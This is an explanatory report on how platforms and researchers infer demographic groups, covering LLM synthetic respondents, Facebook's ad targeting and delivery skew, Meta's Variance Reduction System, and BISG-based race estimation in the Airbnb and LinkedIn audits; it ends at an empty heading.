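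In *Necessary for What?*, Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) tested whether such models rely on information about the individual or on the demographic label. They gave 11 models eight of a respondent's own survey answers, plus a demographic profile, and then swapped the profiles at random. In reality, people with household incomes of $100,000 or more were 45 percentage points more likely to own stocks or similar investments than people earning $30,000 to $50,000. With the swapped profiles, the typical model's answers differed by 51 points between the two income labels in the prompt, but by only 2 points between people who actually had those incomes. A model like this could pass a test of whether it reproduces known group differences while learning almost nothing from the individuals.

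On another point, this study seems to contradict Chen and colleagues, because its models made groups look too similar. Even with the correct profile, the median model produced group differences about a fifth of their real size. The models mostly reproduced differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but the median model reproduced only 22% of the differences in attitudes. Models also reversed some of the differences in attitudes. Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but in seven of the 11 models atheists were more likely to say this.

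The two results can both be right. Wang, Shan and Ku looked only at differences that exist among real people, whereas Chen and colleagues also included questions on which groups barely differ, where a model has more room to exaggerate. The studies also used different models, questions and prompts, so it isn't clear how much each factor contributed to the different results. Either way, the models produced group differences that don't match those among real people. Someone who surveys synthetic Catholics may learn what a language model associates with the word "Catholic", which is a stereotype even if no human holds it.

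Polling organisations have reacted cautiously. Wang, Shan and Ku report that Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, built digital twins of its panellists in 2026 and evaluated them. But Pew says it doesn't use AI to simulate public opinion (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026).

### The case for stereotypes

Some psychologists think the usual warnings about stereotypes are overdone. In *Unasked Questions About Stereotype Accuracy*, Jussim, Stevens and Honeycutt (2018) define a stereotype neutrally, as a belief about a group, and argue that researchers called such beliefs inaccurate for decades without checking. More than 50 studies have now compared people's beliefs with census data, surveys and similar records. For race and gender in the United States and Canada, the correlations are large for social psychology, at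 about 0.7 or higher between a sample's average belief and the facts, and above 0.4 on average for individuals' beliefs.

Jussim and colleagues concede that beliefs about national character are almost completely inaccurate when researchers compare them with personality questionnaires, and that political stereotypes exaggerate real differences, as Bordalo and colleagues also found. But for race and gender, Jussim and colleagues say, people underestimate real differences about as often as they exaggerate them. If so, overweighting distinctive traits can't fully explain how people think about groups.

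Beliefs can correlate highly with the true figures and still be inaccurate, though. If people believed that 40% of older users follow birdwatching, 44% like nursery rhymes and 92% like cooking, their beliefs would correlate perfectly with the true figures of 8%, 12% and 60%, but each would be 32 points too high. Jussim and colleagues recognise this and also look at the size of the errors. Bian and Cimpian object instead that the studies ask for percentages, while in everyday life people rely more on generic beliefs, which are only loosely connected to percentages. In one study they cite, generic beliefs predicted what people expected of a stranger considerably better than the same people's percentage estimates did.

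Jussim and colleagues also argue that an accurate belief about a group should improve guesses about its members, and Bayes' rule supports them. Suppose Walter searches for binoculars, and this search is 20 times as common among people who follow birdwatching as among people who don't. For someone over 60, the search raises the chance that they follow birdwatching from 8% to 63%. For a younger person, it raises the chance from 2% to only 29%. Guesses that ignored age would therefore be less accurate.

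But the same rule limits how much age helps. Without the search, knowing Walter's age raises the chance that he follows birdwatching from 2.78% to 8%, so the best guess is still that he doesn't. With complete information about him, his age adds nothing. Jussim and colleagues illustrate this with height. Once we know that a man is 5 feet 5 inches tall, the average height of men no longer helps us estimate his. A platform already has a record of whether Walter follows birdwatching, so it rarely needs to infer this from his age.

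So the defence holds for the belief that older users are more likely to follow birdwatching, which is true and useful to someone who sells bird feeders. Of every 1,000 older users who see the ad, about 80 follow birdwatching, compared with 28 of every 1,000 users in general. The defence doesn't hold for the belief that older users are birdwatchers. Much of the dispute is about which of these beliefs counts as a "stereotype", and readers can't tell from an affinity index alone which one to form.

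### Reporting habits that reduce the error

The simplest remedy is to print the share next to the index. A reader who sees "8%, index 288" can tell that the trait is more common in this audience than in the baseline, but that most of the audience doesn't have it. Some tools already supply both figures. Pinterest's *Audience insights* gives developers a "ratio" and an "index" for each interest. Audiense's *Understanding scores of DI For LinkedIn* describes a "penetration" score, the share of an audience with a set of attributes, which the tool shows beside the same share for a baseline audience.

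The warning may not be enough if the list is still ranked by the index. Participants in the T-shirt experiment saw every shirt and still overestimated how common the distinctive colour was. A report could list the group's most common interests first and its most distinctive ones separately, so cooking appears above birdwatching. It should also name the comparison group each time, because comparing the group with all users produces a different list from comparing it with people in their fifties.

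Sample sizes and margins of error help readers discount differences that may be due to chance. If eight people in a sample of 100 follow birdwatching, a profile might report only an index of 288. Readers would then not see that the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 15%, and the index anywhere from about 150 to 540.

Reports should also show how much members of the group differ. The 8% might be an average of 14% for older men and 2% for older women, in which case it describes neither. For a persona, the analyst can count how many customers have all five of its traits and how many have two or fewer. If very few customers match the persona, the company should either use several personas or not use any.

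Segments are safer when their names describe behaviour. "People who follow birdwatching" is accurate for everyone in the segment, including the 63% who are under 60, and it also describes the audience a seller of bird feeders wants. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson give similar advice about synthetic personas. When the aim was only to collect a wide range of responses, personas built from random personal details, such as owning a cat named George, usually produced at least as much variety as personas based on race, gender or age.

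If a company does use synthetic respondents to compare groups, it should first test them on questions that real people have already answered. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing the model with a simple table of typical answers by demographic group. Wang, Shan and Ku add the test with swapped profiles, which shows whether the answers depend on the person or on the label. They also suggest counting how many real group differences the model reproduces, misses and reverses, because average accuracy can improve even as the model reverses more of them. When they gave Llama 3.1 8B people's profiles, it came closer to the real group differences on average but reversed 104 more of them.

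## What happens when advertising is aimed at inferred groups?

An advertiser who picks an audience also decides who will not see the ad. This matters little when the ad is for a bird feeder, but people who never see an ad for a flat or a job may miss the chance to apply. US federal law prohibits discrimination in the marketing of housing, jobs and credit. Much of what researchers know about the problem comes from disputes over such ads on Facebook.

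### Facebook's "ethnic affinity" categories

Facebook inferred an "ethnic affinity" for some users, without asking their race, and sold advertisers access to these groups. Advertisers could also target people by location, education, politics and many thousands of interests, some declared by users and others inferred, according to *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024). They could include or exclude everyone with a given ethnic affinity, so the label worked as a proxy for race, even though it nominally described taste and a person could have the affinity without belonging to the group.

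In 2016, reporters from the news organisation ProPublica bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular ethnic affinities, and Facebook ran them (Ali, Korolova and colleagues, 2019, *Discrimination through optimization*). The test showed that landlords could exclude people this way, but it did not measure how many did. Facebook later barred advertisers from using ethnic affinity in ads for housing, jobs and financial services.

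Facebook kept the category for other ads under the name "multicultural affinity". In March 2019, it settled several lawsuits by agreeing to stricter rules. According to Search Engine Journal, advertisers of housing, jobs and credit could no longer select age, gender, ZIP code, multicultural affinity, or any detailed option that appeared to relate to a protected characteristic. In November 2021 the company, by then called Meta, said it would remove "sensitive" options linked to race and politics (Roth, 2021, *Facebook and Instagram will delete ‘sensitive’ ad targeting groups linked to race*). Age, gender and location remained available for most ads.

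The US Department of Housing and Urban Development had meanwhile filed its own complaint in August 2018, and in March 2019 it charged Facebook with "encouraging, enabling, and causing" housing discrimination. Part of the case concerned a map tool that let advertisers draw a red line around an area and exclude its residents, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *Meta Reaches Settlement Regarding Housing Ads*. The department also objected to the menus and to the way Facebook's own algorithms chose who saw an ad. Facebook replied that the department had no evidence that the company's delivery system discriminated.

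The company chose to have the charge heard in federal court, so the case passed to the Justice Department, which sued and announced a settlement on the same day in June 2022. Meta admitted no liability. It paid a penalty of $115,054, the most that the Fair Housing Act then allowed, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* That sum is trivial for a company of Meta's size, and the other terms mattered more. Meta had to give up Special Ad Audiences, the lookalike tool that did not use gender but still produced audiences skewed by gender. It also had to build a system to correct the delivery of housing ads.

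### Why deleting a category is not enough

When a platform deletes a demographic category, the behaviour used to infer it remains in the data. Speicher, Ali and colleagues showed in *Potential for Discrimination in Online Targeted Advertising* (2018) that a malicious advertiser on Facebook could build a highly discriminatory audience without using any sensitive attribute. Facebook offered more than 1,000 predefined attributes and hundreds of thousands of free-form ones, including some interests that correlated strongly with race.

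An invented example shows how quickly such proxies add up. A platform has 10,000 users, of whom 1,300 (13%) are Black. A radio host is followed by 30% of the Black users and 3% of everyone else. An advertiser who excludes the host's followers loses 390 Black users and 261 others, which still leaves most of both groups. The advertiser then excludes the followers of four more celebrities with the same pattern. If the five interests are independent within each group, only 17% of the Black users remain (0.7⁵), compared with 86% of the others (0.97⁵). Black users now make up less than 3% of the audience, although the advertiser never explicitly excluded anyone by race.

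Speicher and colleagues argue that a test for discrimination should be based on the people an advertiser targets, rather than the attributes used to find them. Such a test would also catch advertisers who exclude a group by accident, but it requires knowing or estimating the race of the people in the audience.

### Skewed delivery without skewed targeting

Even an advertiser who targets everyone can end up with a lopsided audience, because the platform chooses which eligible users see the ad. Ali and colleagues showed this on Facebook within a week of the housing charge. They advertised 11 kinds of job, including lumberjack, nurse, janitor and taxi driver. Each job had five ads with different pictures. All the ads ran for the same 24 hours, with the same budget and target audience.

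Facebook told advertisers the gender and region of the people who saw an ad but not their race. The researchers inferred race using voter records from North Carolina, which list it. They took white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a viewer's region indicated the viewer's race. About 10% of the ads reached people outside these regions, and the researchers could not classify those viewers.

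The ads for lumber work reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white. The audience for supermarket cashier jobs was 85% female, and the one for taxi jobs was 75% Black. The audience for janitor jobs was mostly female and mostly Black.

The researchers also advertised homes, varying the price and whether the home was for rent or for sale. The audiences for these ads differed little by gender, but they did differ by race. An estimated 27% of the people who saw the ads for luxury rentals were white, compared with 49% for cheap houses to buy. A generic ad that linked to Google's home page drew about the same racial mix as the luxury rentals, so the cheap houses had the unusual audience, and the 27% figure doesn't show that Facebook steered luxury rentals towards Black users. Delivery can be uneven without steering if, say, more Black than white voters on the list use Facebook. For this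 reason, Ali and colleagues count as skew only differences between ads that ran at the same time to the same target audience.

### Why the audiences were skewed

Price is part of the explanation. Before showing a user an ad, Facebook holds an auction among the ads that target that user, and advertisers compete harder for some people than for others. Ali and colleagues ran the same ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. Men made up over 55% of the people reached at very low budgets, but under 45% at high budgets. Women apparently cost more to reach, so an advertiser with little money loses more of the auctions for them.

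Price can't explain the job ads, because they all had the same budget and faced the same competitors. What differed was Facebook's prediction of who would respond. An ad's score in the auction is roughly:

total value = bid × predicted chance of a response + quality score

Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the platform predicts that 3% of men and 1% of women will click. If we ignore the quality score, the ad is worth 3 cents when the user is a man and 1 cent when the user is a woman. If the best competing ad is always worth 2 cents, the job ad wins only the auctions for men, so only men see it. If equal numbers of men and women saw it, a quarter of the people who clicked would be women. In practice, competing bids and individual predictions vary, which makes the outcome less extreme, but an auction can still turn a modest difference in predicted interest into a large difference in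 who sees the ad.

The researchers wanted to know whether Facebook learned from early viewers' reactions or judged the ads in advance. They took pictures that would stereotypically interest men or women and made them 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but the image file still contained the picture. When the researchers targeted these ads at all US adults, those with hidden "masculine" pictures reached audiences that were about 58% male, compared with 44% for those with hidden "feminine" pictures. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so software must have classified the images. In another test, the researchers swapped the pictures on a bodybuilding ad and a cosmetics ad after six hours. The gender mix of the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women kept clicking at about the same rates.

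The study shows that an employer who asks for a mixed audience can get one that is 90% male without knowing it. It doesn't show that the predictions were wrong, since men may be more likely to click on an ad for lumber work. The results also concern these particular ads, and a different lumberjack ad might have reached a different audience. The people left out can't know that they missed an ad. Users could remove interests that Facebook had assigned to them, but they couldn't see or correct a guess that they were *not* interested in something. Walter might never see a job ad aimed at semi-retired men, because the platform thinks he is a young woman.

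Skewed delivery also makes advertisers' experiments harder to interpret. *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments* (2025) deals with tests in which an advertiser runs two ads to see which works better. Meta's algorithms may show the ads to different kinds of people, so the winning ad may have done better because of who saw it.

### How Meta's correction works

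Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) under the 2022 settlement. Advertisers must declare ads for housing, jobs or credit, and the declaration switches the system on. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Meta staff, describes how it works.

1. The system works out a baseline from the eligible audience, meaning the recent users who fit the advertiser's targeting. The baseline is each group's share of all the ads that these users saw in the previous 30 days.
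2. Once the ad is running, the system counts how many times each group has seen it. Gender comes from users' profiles, and race is an estimate from surname and ZIP code. The system adds random noise to the counts to protect individuals' privacy.
3. It compares the two sets of shares. The "variance" is half the sum of the absolute differences between them, which equals the share of showings that would have to move from one group to another to match the baseline.
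4. When the next eligible user appears, a model decides whether to raise the advertiser's bid for that user. The auction then proceeds as usual.
5. The system counts again at intervals and repeats the process until the campaign ends.

If the baseline is half men and half women, and an ad has been shown to men 70% of the time, the variance is ½ × (20% + 20%), or 20%. In the job ad example, the system might multiply the employer's bid by 2.5 for users the ad has been reaching too rarely. The ad would then be worth 2.5 cents instead of 1 cent for a typical woman, enough to beat the competitor's 2 cents.

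The model that adjusts the bids receives an embedding of the user's behaviour and the direction of the current imbalance, but not the user's gender or race. In training, it gains a point each time the ad is shown to a group that has seen it too little, and loses a point when the group has seen it too much. It therefore has to learn which patterns of behaviour go with which group, so it corrects the skew using the same kind of proxies that can cause it. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system succeeds, the outcome is the same as if it had used gender and race directly.

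Meta launched the system for US housing ads in January 2023 and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads that October, according to Austin's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023). The settlement set targets only for housing ads. The table shows what share of housing ads shown at least 1,000 times had to stay within each limit.

| | Variance of 10% or less | Variance of 5% or less |
|---|---|---|
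| Gender | 91.7% of ads | 84.5% of ads |
| Estimated race | 81.0% of ads | 61.0% of ads |

The consulting firm Guidehouse checked compliance and confirmed in its first reports that Meta had met the targets. Meta proposed and paid the firm, with the Justice Department's consent. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from totals that Meta supplied, but it couldn't check those totals because it had no access to Meta's internal data.

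### What outside tests found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the first independent test in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*. They placed 36 pairs of identical ads for things such as golf, a hair product and university courses. They declared one ad in each pair as housing, which switched on VRS, and left the other undeclared. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20.

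The system did reduce variance. In all 18 pairs that measured race, the variance by race was above 10% without the system and below 10% with it, and in 15 of them it fell below 5%. The variance by gender was already below 5% without the system in 15 of the 18 pairs that measured it, so there was less to correct.

These results look slightly better than they should because Imana and colleagues didn't know Meta's baseline. They estimated it by averaging the audiences of the ads that used VRS, and those ads will be close to their own average. But the estimate, 42% Black and 58% white, was almost the same as the racial mix of the people on the researchers' lists whom Meta had matched to accounts, so the main finding is probably sound.

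Ads corrected with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and each person reached cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, whose ads otherwise skewed towards Black women, the corrected ads reached fewer people in both groups. Imana and colleagues call this "leveling down" because the audience became more balanced without anyone gaining access.

The voluntary extension to jobs and credit did much less. About 43% to 44% of the hair ad's audience was Black when the researchers declared it as a housing ad, compared with 55% to 60% when they declared it as a job or credit ad and 60% to 65% without any correction. Meta's job ads therefore probably don't get the same treatment as its housing ads. This test used a single ad and three audiences, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference is for other ads.

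Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the settlement. It counts showings rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero. It also counts every ad equally, regardless of how often it is shown, and allows 19% of ads to exceed the 10% variance limit for race. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all showings, so Meta could in theory meet the target while leaving most showings uncorrected. The researchers have no evidence that Meta did this.

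Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In most comparisons, this reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money. An ordinary advertiser would struggle to copy the method, because the researchers knew people's race and gender from voter records and Meta bars advertisers of housing, jobs and credit from targeting by gender. That ban, meant to prevent deliberate exclusion, also prevents advertisers from correcting a skew themselves. The researchers suggest that Meta could split the budgets on advertisers' behalf.

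Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends asking users which ads for economic opportunities they want, so that platforms do not have to rely on their own judgement of relevance.

The settlement was due to end on June 27, 2026, along with Meta's duty to meet the housing targets and submit to outside checks. The restrictions on advertisers' choices appear to have continued. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks companies' terms, recorded on July 9 that Meta still required advertisers of housing, jobs and financial services to declare their ads and use limited targeting. But those rules govern what advertisers select and don't correct delivery, so they aren't evidence that VRS is still running.

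### Google's interest cohorts

Google tried a different approach, advertising to groups without tracking individuals across websites. Under its proposal, Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC), the browser would put people with similar browsing habits into a cohort and show websites only the cohort's label. Google gave up the proposal, and by January 2022 Berke and Calacci (2022) were calling their study of it, *Privacy Limitations Of Interest-based Advertising On The Web*, a "post-mortem".

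Hiding individuals in a cohort doesn't necessarily hide their ethnicity. If an ethnic group makes up 13% of all users but 40% of one cohort, that cohort's label is a clue that a user belongs to the group, and an ad delivery algorithm can use the label without any data on ethnicity. If the group makes up about 13% of every cohort, the label reveals almost nothing about ethnicity. The risk therefore depends on how much browsing differs between ethnic groups and how finely the browser divides users into cohorts.

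*Privacy-Friendly Cohort Determination* (2026) proposes that the browser infer a person's professional segment, which keeps their browsing history on their own device. But many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so a segment that names only a profession could still be a proxy for gender.

### The advertisers' case

Advertisers and platforms argue that predicting users' interests benefits everyone, because users see fewer ads that bore them and advertisers waste less money. Facebook told advertisers that a more relevant ad costs less to deliver. The 12% increase in cost that Imana and colleagues measured roughly indicates what an advertiser may lose when a platform overrides its predictions. However, their budget-splitting results suggest that some of that loss comes from how Meta built its system.

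For many products, few people would object to the skew. Ali and colleagues advertised lists of the year's best albums to the same target audience. The people who saw the ad for the general list were 45% white, compared with 80% for the country list and 13% for the hip-hop list. The researchers accept that the platform could simply be showing people relevant ads, as intended, if musical tastes differ that much. Where groups actually respond at different rates, showing an ad equally to all of them will produce fewer responses for the money, even if the platform's predictions are perfect.

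The argument is weaker for job and housing ads, because clicks are a poor measure of what people lose by missing them. A woman who would make a good lumberjack loses just as much by not seeing the ad, however few such women there are. Her group's average is also a poor reason to withhold the ad from her when the employer has asked to reach everyone.

Advertisers also use inferred groups to reach people whom a general campaign misses. For *Into the Unknown*, Corpus and Koenecke (2026) worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google Search and wanted to reach men and women equally. One of its campaigns was set to maximise clicks on the ad, and another to maximise "conversions", meaning further clicks on useful links on the agency's website. The clicks campaign consistently favoured men, possibly because men clicked on the ad more often.

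Corpus and Koenecke then divided the budget equally between campaigns for men and campaigns for women. Google has no gender label for some users, so an advertiser who targets only "male" and "female" misses them. Earlier research suggests that these users are more likely to be poor or non-binary, and a public agency has good reason not to exclude them. Google doesn't let advertisers target this "unknown" group alone, so some of the new campaigns combined it with men or with women. The table gives men's share of the ad showings among users with a gender label.

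| Who the campaigns targeted | Clicks campaign | Conversions campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone together | 55.0% | 48.6% |
| Men and women separately | 52.2% | 52.6% |
| Men and women separately, each with unknown users | 54.7% | 49.4% |

Separate targeting brought the clicks campaign closer to an even split but pushed the conversions campaign further from one. Including unknown users moved both closer to an even split, but by less than one percentage point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. This approach cost less than targeting only men and women, and Corpus and Koenecke call it a useful middle ground. But they estimate that, at the original clicks campaign's scale, it would have reached only about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 for separate targeting. The comparison with the original campaigns is also imprecise, because they ran from April to November and the new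 ones ran for six weeks in January and February.

Splitting the budget also made each showing more expensive than in the general campaign. When men and women were targeted separately, women cost more to reach, so equal budgets bought fewer showings to women. An agency that wants equal audiences would have to spend more on reaching women and keep adjusting the amounts as prices change.

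## Can guessing ethnicity be justified as a way to detect discrimination?

A company with no data on its users' ethnicity can't tell whether its systems treat ethnic groups differently. If it guesses their ethnicity to find out, it creates the sensitive information it had avoided collecting. Ali and colleagues could study race in Facebook's ad delivery only because North Carolina's voter records list each voter's race, and most companies have no such records.

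US lenders may not discriminate by race, but outside mortgage lending they generally may not ask borrowers about it either. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces these rules, therefore uses a proxy to estimate borrowers' race and ethnicity. Its *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* explains the method. The proxy supported a $98 million case against the car lender Ally in 2013, and Republicans in Congress called the method junk science.

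### Estimating ethnicity from a surname and an address

The CFPB's method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines two clues with Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) ÷ Σ P(r′ | s) × P(g | r′)

P(r | s) is the share of people with surname s who belong to group r, based on a US Census list of surnames. P(g | r) is the share of group r's national population that lives in area g. The sum over all groups makes the probabilities add up to 100%.

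The applicant Ruth Hallaway and the figures for her surname and area are invented. The real method uses six groups instead of three.

| Group | Share of Hallaways | Share of the group living in Ruth's area | Product (per 100,000) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 60% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.6 | 23% |
| Black | 30% | 6 in 100,000 | 1.8 | 69% |
| All others | 10% | 2 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 8% |

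Based on her surname alone, Ruth is twice as likely to be white as Black. But living in her area is six times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, so combining the two makes her three times as likely to be Black as white. The formula uses the share of each group that lives in the area rather than the area's ethnic mix, because the surname figures already reflect each group's national size, and an analyst who combined them with the area's mix would count that size twice.

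BISG assumes that surname and address are independent within each group, which fails when relatives live near each other. It also has little information about people whose surnames aren't on the Census list. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) tries to fill this gap with predictions from similar names. According to *STRATA* (2025), BISG is accurate in aggregate but misclassifies about 15% of individual voters in Florida.

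### How an estimate can create or hide a gap

An auditor has to turn these probabilities into a comparison between groups. The obvious way is to label each person with their most likely group, often only if its probability is above a cut-off. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows that this can go badly wrong.

In their example, a lender serves two neighbourhoods. The rich one has 70 applicants from group A and 30 from group B, and the poor one has 30 from A and 70 from B. The lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so it approves 70% of A and 30% of B, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only where people live labels the whole rich neighbourhood A and the whole poor one B, and so measures a gap of 100 points.

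Chen and colleagues propose using the probabilities directly. Each applicant in the rich neighbourhood counts as 0.7 of a person in A and 0.3 of a person in B:

group's approval rate = Σ (probability of membership × outcome) ÷ Σ (probability of membership)

The outcome is 1 for an approval and 0 for a rejection. This gives approval rates of 70% for A and 30% for B, which are exactly right. The method is accurate here because the lender's decisions depend only on the neighbourhood, which is also the auditor's only clue to race. When a lender treats neighbours from different groups differently, probabilities can mislead too. In the table, the second lender also comes from the paper, and the last two are made-up examples with the same applicants. Gaps are in percentage points in A's favour.

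| Whom the lender approves | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the rich area, nobody in the poor one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Rich area: 70% of A, 80% of B; poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 10 | 46 | 18 |
| Rich area: 60% of A, 90% of B; poor area: 20% of A, 30% of B | 0 | 42 | 17 |
| Both areas: 80% of A, 40% of B | 40 | 16 | 6 |

The third lender approves the two groups at the same overall rate, yet both methods find a gap. The fourth lender is the most worrying for an auditor. It halves group B members' chances of a loan wherever they live, which is the plainest kind of discrimination, but an audit using the probabilities misses almost all of it.

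Chen and colleagues also tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which included the applicants' stated race. They estimated race from location alone because the public records omit names. Labels overstated the gap in approvals between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, and probabilities understated it. Most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours, and the probability method did not capture that part of the gap. The labels were also very sensitive to the cut-off, and a 90% cut-off left out 63% of applicants.

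Even when both methods are run, the true figure can fall outside the range between their estimates. It fell between them for these mortgages, but both estimates are too low for the fourth lender and too high for the second and third.

Guessed labels also distort the regressions that auditors use to allow for other differences between customers. Suppose Black drivers pay $1,200 for insurance and white drivers pay $1,000. If 20% of the drivers labelled Black are white, and 5% of those labelled white are Black, the labelled groups average $1,160 and $1,010, so the $200 gap shrinks to $150. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, prove that this kind of mixing can shrink gaps even when most labels are right. In their data on car insurance in North Carolina, labelling errors also varied with an area's racial mix and wealth, so they could enlarge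 gaps too. These distortions matter in practice because insurance regulators in Colorado and New York contemplate tests based on inferred race.

### Airbnb's study of perceived race

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures the race that other people perceive a guest to be, instead of using BISG. Discrimination depends on that perception, whether or not it is correct. Airbnb launched the project in 2020, after Black travellers reported that hosts had turned them away. *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data* (Basu, Berman and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedure, which applies only to users in the United States.

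1. Airbnb counts each guest's accepted and rejected requests. It then blurs or removes unusual counts until every guest left in the table has the same figures as several others.
2. It replaces account numbers with random ones and puts first names and photos in a separate file that only an outside partner can decrypt. It keeps no link between the random numbers and the accounts.
3. People at the partner look at each name and photo and record the race they perceive. Airbnb doesn't let them use software for this.
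4. Airbnb adds the answers to its table and deletes the random numbers. If all the guests with the same counts have the same perceived race, it changes some entries at random, because otherwise anyone who knew a guest's counts could look up the answer.
5. It deletes the table after 30 days.

In simulations, the blurring raised the smallest effect that Airbnb could reliably detect by up to 20%, though a larger sample can offset this. Airbnb rejected BISG because internal research found it too imprecise for this purpose.

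The first results came from 750,000 reservation requests made in 2021, according to Fortune's *Airbnb discrimination study finds evidence of racial bias* (2022). Guests perceived as Black succeeded in booking 91.4% of the time, and guests perceived as white 94.1%. By 2023, the figures were 94.8% and 96.2%, according to Airbnb's *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), so the gap had fallen from 2.7 percentage points to 1.4. The improvement looks smaller when measured by failed bookings, because guests perceived as Black failed to book 46% more often than guests perceived as white in 2021 and still 37% more often in 2023.

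Success rates rose for every group. Airbnb partly credits its own changes, such as letting more guests book without a host's approval, but a comparison of two years can't show how much each change contributed. The gap also reflects more than hosts' prejudice. Airbnb found that guests perceived as Black or Latino had fewer reviews, which makes booking harder. It therefore began letting people who travel on someone else's booking receive reviews, which didn't require knowing any individual's race.

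The partner's perceptions may also differ from the hosts'. Airbnb now shows hosts a guest's photo only once a booking is confirmed, so the partner judges from a photo the host hasn't seen.

### LinkedIn's encrypted estimates

LinkedIn asks US members to state their race or ethnicity voluntarily, and about 6% have done so. *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024) describes LinkedIn's method for estimating the rest. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company now uses this method on live systems.

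One team at LinkedIn calculates BISG probabilities and combines them with members' own survey answers. It first changes about 5% of those answers at random, so nobody can be sure that a given record is true. It also lowers very high probabilities, which would otherwise reveal who had answered the survey. Another team holds the results of the system under test, such as how well it ranked jobs for each member. The teams encrypt their data and match it without revealing members' identities. The encryption lets the first team add up results it can't read, and the second team decrypts only the totals for each group. LinkedIn then deletes the individual data.

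Chen and colleagues proposed this calculation. It would count Ruth as 0.69 of a Black member and 0.23 of a white member, without assigning her to either group.

LinkedIn found no statistically significant disparity in either of the two systems it reports on, one that ranks members and one that recommends items to them. This is less reassuring than it sounds because, as with the fourth lender, probabilities can hide unequal treatment of people with similar names and addresses. Osoba and colleagues also acknowledge that members with uninformative names and addresses pull the measured gaps towards zero. Their margins of error leave out the uncertainty in BISG itself. A test with artificial data showed that the encrypted arithmetic was almost exact, but it couldn't check whether the estimates of race were right.

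Neither company uses the estimates to make decisions about individuals. Airbnb tells users it won't use perceived race for marketing or to change anyone's experience. Meta's Variance Reduction System, by contrast, uses similar estimates to change who sees an ad.

### Consent and self-report

Airbnb includes eligible users in the study unless they find a privacy setting and turn it off, so many of them have probably never heard of the study. LinkedIn's survey is voluntary, but members who leave it blank can still have their ethnicity estimated from their name and address.

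Relying only on people who volunteer their ethnicity would solve the consent problem, and the sample would not have to be enormous. With one request per guest, about 1,400 guests from each group would give an auditor an 80% chance of detecting a gap the size of Airbnb's in 2021. But people who answer may differ from people who don't. LinkedIn tried to correct for this statistically and got the direction of disparities right, but could not reliably estimate their size. Self-reports are still a valuable check on the estimates, provided that auditors keep in mind who didn't answer.

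### Errors and fixed categories

Misclassification can affect some members of a group more than others. If a woman took her surname from a husband of another race, BISG treats his family's name as evidence about her race. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) shows that this biases estimates when such women differ from others in their group. Suppose 10% of a group's women took a surname this way and earn $70,000, while the rest earn $60,000. If BISG counts each of the 10% as 0.2 of a group member and each of the rest as 0.8, the estimated average is about $60,300 instead of $61,000, even before the auditor mistakenly counts anyone from another group.

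Even a perfect estimate is limited by the available categories. LinkedIn uses six, including "Multiple", but none for people of Middle Eastern descent. The US government added a Middle Eastern or North African category in 2024, but federal agencies have until 2029 to adopt it. Similarly, an audit that infers gender from first names and allows only "man" and "woman" can't detect unfair treatment of non-binary people, however accurate it is for everyone else.

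The usual defence of guessing ethnicity is that people who discriminate also use crude categories, so an audit needs those categories to detect the harm. This is convincing for Airbnb, which measures perceptions and doesn't claim to know anyone's identity. It is less convincing where a country has no agreed categories. Osoba and colleagues point out that migration status, religion, and Roma or African descent matter to different degrees across the EU. BISG also depends on US Census tables, so LinkedIn can't simply reuse its method in Britain. The equality regulator there has examined LinkedIn's job-ad targeting tools, according to The ODI's *Data Ethics Professionals #16*, an event notice from a non-profit that works on data policy.

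### Aggregation and later use

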